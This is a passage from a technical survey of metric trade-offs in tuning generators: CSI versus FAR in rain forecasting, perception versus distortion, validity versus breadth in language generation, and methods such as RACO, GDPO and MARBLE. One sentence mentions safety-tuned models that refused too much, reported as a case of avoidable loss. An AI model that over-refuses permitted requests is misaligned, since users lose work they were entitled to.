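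For the original forecast in the rain example, κ₁ is 0.375 and κ₂ is 1. The wide forecast lowers M + 0.375F from 62.5 to 53.75, so its CSI is better. It also raises M + F from 100 to 110, so its FAR is worse.

The gap between the two weights depends on how many false alarms the forecaster gives relative to real events, since κ₂ = κ₁(1 + P/F₀). When false alarms far outnumber real events, the weights are nearly equal and the metrics seldom disagree. The gap widens as false alarms become fewer. Finley's tornado forecasts are an intermediate case, with weights of 0.23 and 0.39.

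### Which cells to mark

These weights lead to a rule for individual cells. Suppose a cell has a chance q of rain and the forecaster considers marking it. With probability q this turns a miss into a hit, and otherwise it adds a false alarm. The expected change in M + κF is −q + κ(1 − q), which is negative when

q > κ/(1 + κ)

Yu and colleagues give the same threshold in another form in their appendix. For a single rain intensity, the forecast that minimises their smoothed version of the weighted count exceeds that intensity exactly where the chance of rain is above κ/(1+κ).

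With κ₁, the threshold is CSI₀/(1 + CSI₀), and with κ₂ it is H₀/(H₀ + F₀), the forecast's precision. For the original forecast, these are the break-even points of 27% and 50% from the first section. CSI cannot exceed 1, so its threshold never exceeds 50%, and a cell that is more likely wet than dry is always worth marking for CSI. The threshold for FAR can exceed 50%, so a forecaster whose precision is 80% worsens FAR by marking a cell with a 75% chance of rain, even though leaving it unmarked would usually be a mistake.

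### Tuning on FAR alone

The FAR threshold rises as FAR improves. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, precision is the average chance of rain over the marked cells. Unless these cells all have the same chance of rain, some are below the average. Unmarking those cells raises the average, which can leave more cells below it.

Suppose a map has 100 cells at each of five chances of rain (90%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 20%) and no chance of rain elsewhere. Rain then falls on 270 cells on average. The table uses average counts to show the results of marking only the cells above a chosen probability as rainy.

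| Cells marked | Hits | False alarms | CSI | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 270 | 230 | 0.540 | 0.460 |
| 40% and above | 250 | 150 | 0.595 | 0.375 |
| 50% and above | 210 | 90 | 0.583 | 0.300 |
| 70% and above | 160 | 40 | 0.516 | 0.200 |
| 90% only | 90 | 10 | 0.321 | 0.100 |

A forecaster who marks all five groups has a precision of 54%, so unmarking the 20%, 40% and 50% cells improves FAR. That raises precision to 80%, so keeping the 70% cells marked now worsens FAR too. Unmarking them leaves only the surest cells marked and misses two-thirds of the rain. Marking just one of those cells would give the same expected share of false alarms, so a forecaster scored only on FAR has no reason to mark more. FAR alone therefore has a degenerate optimum, where the forecast scores very well but is almost useless.

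The threshold for CSI also moves, but it settles at 37% when the top four groups are marked. This falls between the 20% and 40% groups, so no further change improves CSI. Yu and colleagues avoid the runaway for FAR by calculating κ₂ once, before tuning, which keeps the threshold at the reference's precision. Tuning with this weight still lowered FAR at the expense of CSI.

The first row of the table is worse than the second on both metrics, so a forecaster who marks all five groups can improve both by switching to the second row. From the second row to the last, every step improves FAR and worsens CSI. Choosing different cells would not help, because for any number of marked cells, marking the most likely ones gives the most hits and the fewest false alarms on average. If these probabilities are the best that the available data allow, no tuning method can remove the conflict between the last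 four rows.

### Four regions around a forecast

A graph with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis shows how much room the calculation leaves for improvement. The reference forecast is a point on this graph. All forecasts with the same FAR as the reference lie on a line of slope κ₂ through that point and the origin. All forecasts with the same CSI as the reference lie on a flatter line of slope κ₁, which passes through the same point and meets the horizontal axis at −P. The two lines divide the possible forecasts into four regions.

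| Region | CSI | FAR | Example, relative to the original forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both lines | Better | Better | Skilful forecast |
| Between the lines, to the right | Better | Worse | Wide forecast |
| Between the lines, to the left | Worse | Better | Narrow forecast |
| Below both lines | Worse | Worse | Adding 50 cells with a 10% chance of rain |

The algebra does not rule out forecasts in the region above both lines. Whether a forecaster can produce one depends on the information it has and how well it already uses that information.

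The calculation also applies to only one table of counts, whereas published scores such as CSI-M average over many. A small change in the weighted errors changes a table's CSI in proportion to 1/(P + F₀), so one extra hit raises CSI-M far more in rare heavy rain than in common light rain. Both averaged metrics can therefore improve even if one of them gets worse at some rain intensities.

### Accurate outputs and realistic ones

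A generator normally samples a whole map instead of marking each cell where rain is likely enough. If it has learned the weather perfectly, a cell with a 20% chance of rain is wet in 20% of its samples. For the five groups above, such samples average 175 hits and 95 false alarms, with a CSI of about 0.48 and a FAR of about 0.35. Marking every cell with at least a 50% chance of rain gives a CSI of 0.583 and a FAR of 0.30, which is better on both metrics.

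So even a perfect generator's samples lie inside the frontier for CSI and FAR, and tuning could improve both by making the generator produce nearly the same high-scoring map every time. Those maps would no longer resemble real radar images, in which rain often falls in unlikely places. In a related result, Yu and colleagues prove that a single fixed map can reach the lowest possible value of their own scoring loss, so random variation between samples brings no benefit.

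Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general theorem about this loss of realism. They considered image restoration, in which an algorithm receives a degraded image Y, such as a noisy or blurred photograph, and tries to recover the original X. Its output X̂ may involve chance, but it depends on X only through Y. They defined two quantities, both better when lower:

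- Distortion is the average of some measure Δ of the difference between the original and the output, such as the squared error.
- The perceptual index is a divergence d between the distribution of original images, p_X, and the distribution of outputs, p_X̂. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The perceptual index is related to how well people can tell outputs from real images. If an observer sees either a real image or an output, with equal probability, the best possible chance of identifying which it is equals one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions, so at a distance of zero no observer can do better than guessing. Total variation distance is one of the divergences that the theorem covers.

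The frontier is the function

P(D) = the smallest d(p_X, p_X̂) that any algorithm can reach with an average distortion of at most D

(This P is unrelated to the number of rainy cells.) By the theorem, P(D) never increases as D grows, and it is convex if d is convex in its second argument, which is true of the common divergences. The first part follows from the definition. Every algorithm allowed at one distortion level is still allowed at a higher one, so the smallest divergence cannot go up.

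For the second part, suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each image, whether to use the best algorithm for distortion D₁ or the best one for D₂. The average distortion is then at most halfway between D₁ and D₂. The outputs are an even mixture of the two algorithms' outputs, and for a convex divergence, a mixture is no farther from p_X than the two are on average. P at the halfway point is therefore no higher than the average of P(D₁) and P(D₂). The same argument with a biased coin applies to the other points between D₁ and D₂.

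Because the trade-off curve is convex, the last improvements in either metric worsen the other the most. Blau and Michaeli illustrate this with a normally distributed signal and noise, where the algorithm can only multiply the noisy signal by a constant. If signal and noise both have a variance of 1, their formulas give the smallest squared error, 0.50, for a multiplier of 0.5. The outputs then have half the variance of the real signal and a KL divergence of 0.153 from it. Raising the multiplier to 0.57 increases the error by only 2% but reduces the divergence to 0.053. Perfect realism, where the two distributions are identical, requires a multiplier of 0.71 and raises the error to 0.586, 17% above the minimum.

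Perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible squared error. An algorithm can reach this bound by sampling from the distribution of originals that are consistent with the degraded image. The sample and the true original are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance, and the variance is the smallest possible error.

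### How far the perception-distortion theorem reaches

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the distortion measure, so it still applies to a better-designed one. But it only shows that P(D) never increases. P(D) can also be flat, in which case the two metrics don't conflict. For example, if the degraded image determines the original, one algorithm can achieve both zero distortion and perfect perceptual quality. Some noisy problems also have no conflict. If a signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise is symmetric, guessing the signal from the sign of the observation minimises the error rate and also produces each value half of the time, which matches the signal's distribution.

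Blau and Michaeli prove that such cases are fragile. If the degradation destroys information and only one algorithm minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of images and degradations can stop the minimiser's output distribution from matching that of the original images. If several algorithms tie for the smallest distortion, at least one has the wrong output distribution, though another may have the right one.

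The definition of perceptual quality also limits what the theorem implies. An algorithm that ignores its input and returns a random real photograph gets a perfect perceptual quality index. More importantly for rain forecasts, the framework counts LPIPS, CSI and FAR as distortion measures, because each compares an output with the true image. The theorem predicts a conflict between any of these and the realism of the outputs as a group, but not between CSI and LPIPS. Researchers who see LPIPS worsen as CSI rises therefore need another explanation or a more specific argument.

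The frontier can be calculated exactly for small problems. In *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024) considered signals with finitely many possible values and used a linear programme to find the least distortion possible at each level of perceptual quality. The resulting frontier is always a chain of straight segments. Along each segment, a given improvement in realism always adds the same amount of distortion, and that amount changes abruptly where two segments meet. The calculation requires the joint probabilities of the original and degraded signals, which nobody knows for radar maps or photographs.

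### Valid outputs and varied ones

Theorists have found a similar tension for text, between avoiding invalid outputs and covering all the valid ones. They study it in a game that *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) introduced. An adversary chooses a target language, which is an infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates. The generator knows only the list. The adversary then reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and after each one the generator must produce a string that has not yet been revealed. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid, meaning that they belong to the target language.

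Success is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was a surprise because, for most such lists, no algorithm can identify the target language. However, the original algorithm keeps narrowing its output to smaller sets of safe strings, and may end up covering a vanishing share of the language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that full coverage is usually impossible for a generator that must also avoid invalid output. In their version, the generator trains on random samples from the target. It is consistent if, as the number of samples grows, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string it has not seen goes to one. If no algorithm can identify the target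 from examples, no generator in a large class achieves both. The class contains every generator for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output, including any system that writes one token at a time with finite computation per token, as current language models do.

The proof is by contradiction. If a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would be exactly the unseen part of the target language. Testing strings against that set would eventually identify the language, which is impossible by assumption.

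A small example shows how the adversary wins. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. For each n, another contains only the numbers from −n upward. The adversary reveals numbers from −1 upward until the generator's range matches the language that starts at −1, which it must eventually do because that language could be the target. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues upward from there until the generator adjusts, then reveals −3, and so on forever. Every whole number is eventually listed, but the generator wrongly excludes valid numbers infinitely often. A generator that gives up breadth can easily stay valid here by producing ever larger positive numbers, since these belong to every candidate language.

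### What changes when breadth is partial

Full coverage is a strict requirement, and later results depend heavily on what replaces it. Kalavasis and colleagues allowed the generator to miss a finite number of strings, but the impossibility result still held for generators that eventually settle on a fixed range. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, used a weaker requirement. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and measured what share of the first N the generator ever produces, as N grows. They found an algorithm that stays valid and always covers at least a fixed positive share.

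Later work raised the guaranteed share to one half, the highest possible. The limit comes from the generator and the adversary taking turns, not from invalid outputs. The generator gets no credit for strings that the adversary reveals first, so the adversary can claim about half of the target's strings even if the generator knows the target. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore describes validity and breadth as always compatible under this measure. But the paper also considers a local measure, which requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. Under that measure, the guaranteed coverage is zero for some lists of candidates.

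Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, calculated the best local coverage exactly. If the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed share for each target is between zero and one half, and a single generator achieves the best value for every target. In two or more dimensions, a different conflict can appear. They built a family of languages in which one valid generator can guarantee a share of 1/4 for a particular language, and another can guarantee 1/2 for all the rest. Any single generator that guarantees x for the first and y for the rest must satisfy

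x + y ≤ 1/2

so a generator that reaches 1/2 for the others can guarantee nothing for the first. Roughly, each block of four neighbouring points supplies at most one useful output, which can help to cover either horizontal or vertical regions. The generator must commit before the examples reveal which kind of coverage the target needs. Both generators eventually stop making errors, so the trade-off here is between coverage of different possible targets.

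If validity and breadth traded off, a generator allowed more errors should be able to cover more. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, tested this by allowing errors to continue forever at a limited rate. For any breadth α up to one half and any error rate β above zero, they constructed a collection of languages where a generator can achieve both. No generator for that collection can have a lower error rate, even if it gives up breadth entirely, and none can have greater breadth, however many errors it makes. The two metrics therefore do not trade off in these collections. However, the collections are uncountable, unlike those in the earlier theorems, so they are further from anything a developer would meet.

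Depending on the definition of breadth, avoiding invention while keeping variety is thus impossible, fully possible or subject to two separate limits. The captioning models in the previous section invented fewer objects and omitted more, which resembles the tension in these theorems, but their hit rate measures partial coverage, while the strongest impossibility results concern full coverage. The theorems also describe behaviour after unlimited examples and against a worst-case adversary, so we cannot use them to predict how much breadth a model must lose in a particular round of tuning.

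### Whether a given generator is on the frontier

A theorem of this type proves that a frontier exists, but it explains a measured trade-off only if the generator was on or near that frontier before tuning. Blau and Michaeli note that distortion and perceptual quality can improve together far from the frontier, and that one improves at the other's expense only near it. When they plotted 16 algorithms for enlarging images, none had both low distortion and high realism, and among the algorithms closest to that combination, better realism came with more distortion. That pattern fits the theorem, but the absence of an algorithm with both may also mean that nobody had built one yet.

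Several generators in the previous section were clearly not on the frontier, including Lee's original caption model and the safety-tuned models that refused too much. In AlignPre's experiments, larger untuned generators improved on smaller ones in CSI, FAR and LPIPS at once with the same radar inputs, so the smaller ones had not used all the information in those inputs.

Better information can also move the frontier, so that both metrics improve. In the example with five groups of cells, suppose a new radar splits the 100 cells with a 50% chance of rain into 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 10% chance. The forecast with the best CSI had 250 hits and 150 false alarms. Unmarking the 50 unlikely cells removes 5 hits and 45 false alarms, which raises CSI from 0.595 to 0.653 and lowers FAR from 0.375 to 0.30. With perfect information, every cell would have a chance of either 0 or 100%, and one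 map would be best on both metrics, so the conflict comes from uncertainty as well as from the metrics.

*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) extended the earlier theorem to compression, where a sender decides how much information the receiver gets, and measured the effect in bits. One example is a stream of zeros and ones in which 10% are ones. If the receiver gets no information, always answering zero is wrong 10% of the time but never produces a one. Answering one at random 10% of the time gives a realistic stream but is wrong 18% of the time. At about 0.47 bits per symbol, the receiver can reproduce the stream exactly, so the conflict disappears. Between these extremes, the trade-off goes from severe to mild as the number of bits increases. Researchers have since developed this into a theory of its own, which *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026)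 traces from the mathematics to practical compression.

In the setting of the language theorems, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth become compatible for every countable list of candidate languages if the generator also sees invalid strings labelled as such. They suggest that feedback during tuning could supply this information. Preference tuning fits this setting only loosely, because a dispreferred answer is often valid but worse than the other one. Still, the result suggests that changing the training data can remove a conflict between two metrics, even if the metrics stay the same.

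To prove that a real generator is on the frontier, researchers would need to know the true probability that each output is right, which they rarely do, but a single counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. For rain forecasts, a researcher can vary the alarm threshold on the untuned generator's ensemble and plot hits against false alarms. If the tuned forecast lies on that curve, changing the threshold would have produced the same hits and false alarms as tuning. If it lies above the curve, with more hits for the same number of false alarms, the untuned generator had room to improve on both metrics.

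## Second explanation: the tuning procedure creates the conflict

If a generator starts inside the frontier and tuning still worsens one of two metrics, a better procedure could have avoided the loss. Several earlier results fit this description. When VoiceTTA's developers rewarded both intelligibility and style, its voice came close to its best on both, and even a perfect rain generator produces samples whose CSI and FAR could both be improved. Researchers have identified several reasons why tuning misses such improvements and proposed fixes for most of them.

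### Opposed gradients

Tuning changes a generator's parameters in many small steps. A metric's gradient lists how fast the metric rises as each parameter increases. The inner product of the gradient and a small step, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, is approximately how much the step changes the metric. A small step along one metric's gradient improves that metric, but it worsens a second metric if the two gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative.

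Suppose a rain generator has only two parameters, one for how widely it spreads rain and one for how accurately it places it. Increasing the width by one unit raises CSI by 2 points and lowers precision (1 − FAR) by 1 point, while increasing placement accuracy by one unit raises both by 1 point. The gradients are then (2, 1) for CSI and (−1, 1) for precision. Their inner product is negative, 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so they conflict. The table shows the effect of moving the parameters by 0.1 times the given direction.

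| Step | Direction | Change in CSI | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI alone | (2, 1) | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| Precision alone | (−1, 1) | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Sum with equal weights | (1, 2) | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | (1.4, 1) | +0.38 | −0.04 |
| The same weights, with RACO's correction | (0.91, 1.49) | +0.33 | +0.06 |

Tuning on CSI alone mostly widens the rain areas, which lowers precision. This generator is not on the frontier, because the equal sum improves both metrics. A negative inner product therefore shows that tuning on one metric will hurt the other, but not that the loss is unavoidable. Small steps can improve both metrics unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Optimisation theorists call a point where either condition holds Pareto critical. A generator can reach such a point well inside the frontier, even though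 other generators would score better on both metrics.

A developer who cares more about CSI might choose weights of 0.8 for CSI and 0.2 for precision, and the weighted step then worsens precision. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method, RACO, to correct such steps. RACO trains a language model on preference pairs, with a separate DPO loss for each objective. At every step it averages the gradients using the developer's weights, then searches within a limited distance of this average for the direction that most helps whichever objective gains least. This adds a correction made from a mixture of the objectives' gradients. In the example, the correction uses only the precision gradient. When the distance is set to 40% of the average gradient's length, as it was for two of the models in the paper's experiments, the corrected step in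 the example improves both metrics.

The search comes from an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent, which can put most of the correction on the objective that matters least to the developer. RACO therefore clips the mixture so that no objective's share exceeds its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a mixture of 30% and 70% becomes 30% and 20%, so the favoured objective gets the larger share.

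Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, with human-judged quality and shortness as the two objectives. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. On these pairs the two DPO losses have exactly opposed gradients, so any improvement in both objectives had to come from the other pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, Llama-3.1-8B learned to favour the better summaries under all three methods tested, but only RACO also strengthened the model's preference for shorter ones. Across five settings of the weights, RACO reached better combinations of quality and shortness than plain weighted training and than AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training.

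The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less uniform. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, chose RACO's answers over those of the other methods in 43% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the weights. RACO won every comparison when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8 and lost several when harmlessness had an equal or larger weight.

The paper proves that any point where RACO's training settles is a critical point of the same weighted loss that plain training minimises. The correction can therefore help only by leading training to a different critical point, or by taking a better route when training stops before it settles.

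### Rewards on different scales

In the two-parameter example, a weighted sum improves both metrics when the weight on CSI is between 0.2 and 2 times the weight on precision. Recording CSI in units one-tenth as large multiplies its gradient by ten. The equally weighted sum then points along (19, 11), and the same step lowers precision by 0.8 points. Only the units have changed, so they are the source of this conflict.

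Image scores differ in scale by more than this. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, an aesthetic score, and the preference predictors HPS and PickScore. In its sample images, the aesthetic scores run from 4.09 to 4.62 and the HPS scores from 0.23 to 0.30. An ordinary difference in aesthetic score is larger than the whole range of HPS, so HPS has little effect on a plain sum of the scores.

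BalancedDPO replaces the sum with a vote. Each score counts as one vote for the higher-scoring of two images, regardless of the margin, and the image with more votes becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO pair. With four scores, the vote can tie, and the paper arbitrarily resolves ties in favor of the second image. The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator every 100 steps, so the generator can move farther from where it started.

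Tamboli and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several kinds of labels. For each prompt and score, they compared the best of five images from the tuned generator with the best of five from the original. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the tuned generator won.

| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
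| CLIP alone | 11.5 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| PickScore alone | 80.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Aesthetics alone | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

The raw sum gave results close to those from aesthetics alone on every metric except HPS, as expected from the difference in scale. Normalising each score before adding raised all four win rates. The vote did much better than the normalised sum on CLIP and modestly better on the other metrics.

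Two results make it hard to credit the vote with all of this. The generator tuned on PickScore lost to the original on PickScore itself, so tuning on a metric's labels did not always improve that metric. The changing reference model also mattered a great deal. Without it, the generator tuned on the vote had a win rate of only 63.0% on HPS and 47.1% on PickScore, lower than standard DPO training on human choices (70.7% and 56.2%). The test used the same four scores as the vote, so it does not show whether people would like the images better.

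### Normalising after summing

GRPO normalises each output's reward against the rest of its group. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalising the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding before normalising can give different combinations of rewards the same training signal.

GRPO can give the same reinforcement to an output that is good on both metrics as to one that is good on only one. For example, each group might have two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, such as for a correct answer and an acceptable length. In one group, the first output fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO converts both pairs of totals into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues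 do).

GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results. The first group still gives −0.71 and +0.71, but the second gives −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then normalises over the whole training batch, which keeps the numbers in a stable range without removing the difference between groups.

The change also prevents a reward with a wide range from dominating. In one of the paper's tasks, a language model learns to call software tools and receives a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose three outputs earn 3, 1 and 0 for correctness, and 0, 1 and 1 for format. The totals are 3, 2 and 1, so GRPO's advantages are +1, 0 and −1, and training favours the first output, which has the wrong format. GDPO's advantages before the final step are −0.06, +0.36 and −0.30, which favour the second output, which has the right format and the second-highest correctness reward.

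GDPO cannot break every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. With equal weights, the separate advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly, contrary to their statement that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. When the rewards rank the outputs in opposite orders, the developer still has to decide which reward matters more.

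In the tool-calling task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3% (all averaged over five runs). Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but accuracy was then 29.3% and no output had the correct format.

The mathematics experiments are more directly relevant to trade-offs. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

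| Tuning | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Tuning with GRPO shortened the model's responses but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. GDPO, with the same rewards, lowered it by about two, which suggests that the tuning method caused part of the apparent trade-off between brevity and correctness. Both methods learned the easy length reward first, and correctness fell as they did. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses were too long. Withholding the length reward from incorrect answers worked better. Combined with GDPO, this change made the model slightly more accurate and much briefer than it was before tuning.

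The original model was therefore inside the frontier, and much of GRPO's loss was avoidable. The competition set has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point gain over the original is uncertain, but the avoidable part of the loss does not depend on that gain. The tuned models still showed a trade-off between accuracy and brevity, since the most accurate one exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, GDPO recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that GRPO had lost on AIME, so better normalisation does not always remove most of the conflict.

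### Examples that inform about one reward

Developers of image generators often train on prompts that test different abilities. A prompt for a shop sign tests spelling, for example, while a picture of a cat contains no text to check. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "specialist sample" for an output that is informative for only some of the rewards. They argue that combining the rewards in a weighted sum dilutes what the generator can learn from such a sample.

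Suppose training uses five rewards, each with a weight of 0.2, and an image of a sign has an advantage of 2 for spelling. Spelling contributes 0.4 to the total advantage. If the other four advantages are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4. The total is then negative about 16% of the time, and in those cases training makes the well-spelled sign less likely.

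Zhao and colleagues measured this effect while tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. In 80% of the mini-batches (the small sets of examples used for each step), the weighted-sum update had a negative inner product with the gradient of at least one reward.

MARBLE normalises each reward separately and calculates its gradient. It rescales these gradients to length 1 and looks for their shortest weighted average, using non-negative weights that sum to one. This average never has a negative inner product with any of the rescaled gradients. For two rewards, it is the midpoint of the two rescaled gradients. In the two-parameter rain example, the midpoint is (0.09, 0.58). Moving in that direction improves both CSI and precision, and the direction does not depend on the units of either metric.

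Calculating five gradients at every step nearly halves the training speed. MARBLE therefore solves for the weights only once every ten steps, smooths them over time, and uses them to combine the advantages during the steps in between. This brings the speed back to 97% of ordinary weighted training. MARBLE builds on the loss in Zheng's *DiffusionNFT*, with which combining advantages using fixed weights has exactly the same effect as combining the gradients using those weights.

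Given that equivalence, dilution still occurs in MARBLE between solves. It trains on a weighted sum of normalised advantages, so a sign contributes only a share of its spelling advantage. MARBLE differs from ordinary weighted training by normalising the advantages separately and adapting the weights as training proceeds.

The table gives the scores on the five training rewards. GenEval checks for the requested objects and OCR checks for the requested text. Higher is better for all five. The original model here uses guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the match with the prompt. The last three rows come from separate runs that compare versions of MARBLE.

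| Generator | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| One stage after another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| MARBLE, comparison run | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
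| New weights at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

The weighted sum worsened PickScore and CLIP relative to the original generator, while MARBLE improved all five scores, though CLIP only barely. Tuning on the rewards in hand-designed stages also improved all five and matched or beat the weighted sum on each, so the weighted-sum generator was inside the frontier. MARBLE and the staged generator each beat the other on some scores, with the staged generator ahead on PickScore and CLIP.

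The last rows give reason to doubt that the balancing step is the main cause of the improvement. Solving for new weights at every step follows the theory most closely, yet it gave almost the same scores as the plain weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the weights fluctuating between mini-batches. Fixed equal weights, which need no solver, matched the full method on PickScore and came close on HPS, but did worse on objects and text. Adaptive weights seem to help with the harder rewards if they change slowly. Fixed weights that favoured those rewards might have done the same.

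### One success in several tries

A conflict can also arise when two metrics agree about every individual input. For mathematics and programming, developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

which rises whenever p rises. Nevertheless, training for pass@k sometimes lowers pass@1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain how.

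The gradient of pass@k for one problem is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem in one attempt. This factor is large for hard problems and almost zero for easy ones. With k = 8, it is 3.8 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and about 0.0001 for one that it solves 80% of the time. Because all problems share the same parameters, a step that raises the pass rate on the hard problem may lower it on the easy one, and the pass@8 gradient gives that drop almost no weight.

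Suppose a step raises the chance of solving the hard problem from 10% to 11% and lowers the chance of solving the easy one from 80% to 78%. Average pass@1 falls from 45% to 44.5%, but average pass@8 rises from 78.5% to 80.3%, because pass@8 rises from 57.0% to 60.6% on the hard problem and stays above 99.99% on the easy one.

The average gradients for pass@1 and pass@k conflict only if some problems have gradients that oppose the overall pass@1 gradient and pass@k gives those problems enough extra weight. If hard and easy problems benefit from the same changes, training for pass@k improves both metrics.

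Barakat and colleagues tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 other problems. Over 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They also tracked the cosine similarity of the two gradients (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths), which ranges from −1 to 1. It fell from +0.03 to −0.25 over the run and was already negative at step 125, when pass@1 had hardly changed. This timing fits the proposed mechanism, but ruling out forgetting would require a run of the same length tuned for pass@1.

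A model that solved every problem would score highest on both metrics, so the metrics themselves don't force a permanent trade-off. A small model may still lack the capacity to get better at hard problems without getting worse at easy ones. In that case, changing the weights on problems would only trade one metric for the other. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the weight on hard problems or correcting training steps that would lower pass@1.

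### Plain sums in multi-task learning

Researchers had already debated gradient conflict in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. They proposed many specialised optimisers that use each task's gradient separately. MGDA, for example, uses the same shortest-average calculation as MARBLE, and PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes another task's gradient. Two papers from 2022 found that these methods performed little better than simply adding the task losses together.

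*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these specialised optimisers with the unweighted sum of the losses. The tests covered pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the sum when it was used with standard methods for limiting overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) and stabilising training. The sum was also much faster. PCGrad took about 35 times as long on the face data, and on 50 robot tasks it took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the sum.

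As a partial explanation, the researchers suggest that the optimisers protect against overfitting. MGDA can stop at any point where no small step improves every task, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. Stopping early fits the training data less closely. On the face data, minimising the plain sum of the losses was enough to bring the training losses close to their minimum, so conflicting gradients had not prevented the model from learning all 40 tasks. Masking parts of the gradients at random also gave nearly the same results as GradDrop, an optimiser that masks them according to their conflicts.

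In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from large experiments on language and vision tasks. The specialised methods did no better than conventional optimisation could. Kurin and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that tuning the weights of the sum was enough to match the specialised methods.

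Some of the disagreement with earlier work came from weak baselines. One published result for the plain sum on the robot tasks was much lower, which Kurin and colleagues attribute to missing reward normalisation. The same problem could affect comparisons on generators. In both BalancedDPO and GDPO, normalising each reward separately and then adding them accounted for a substantial gain, so a new optimiser tested only against a sum of raw rewards may get credit for a gain that comes from rescaling the rewards.

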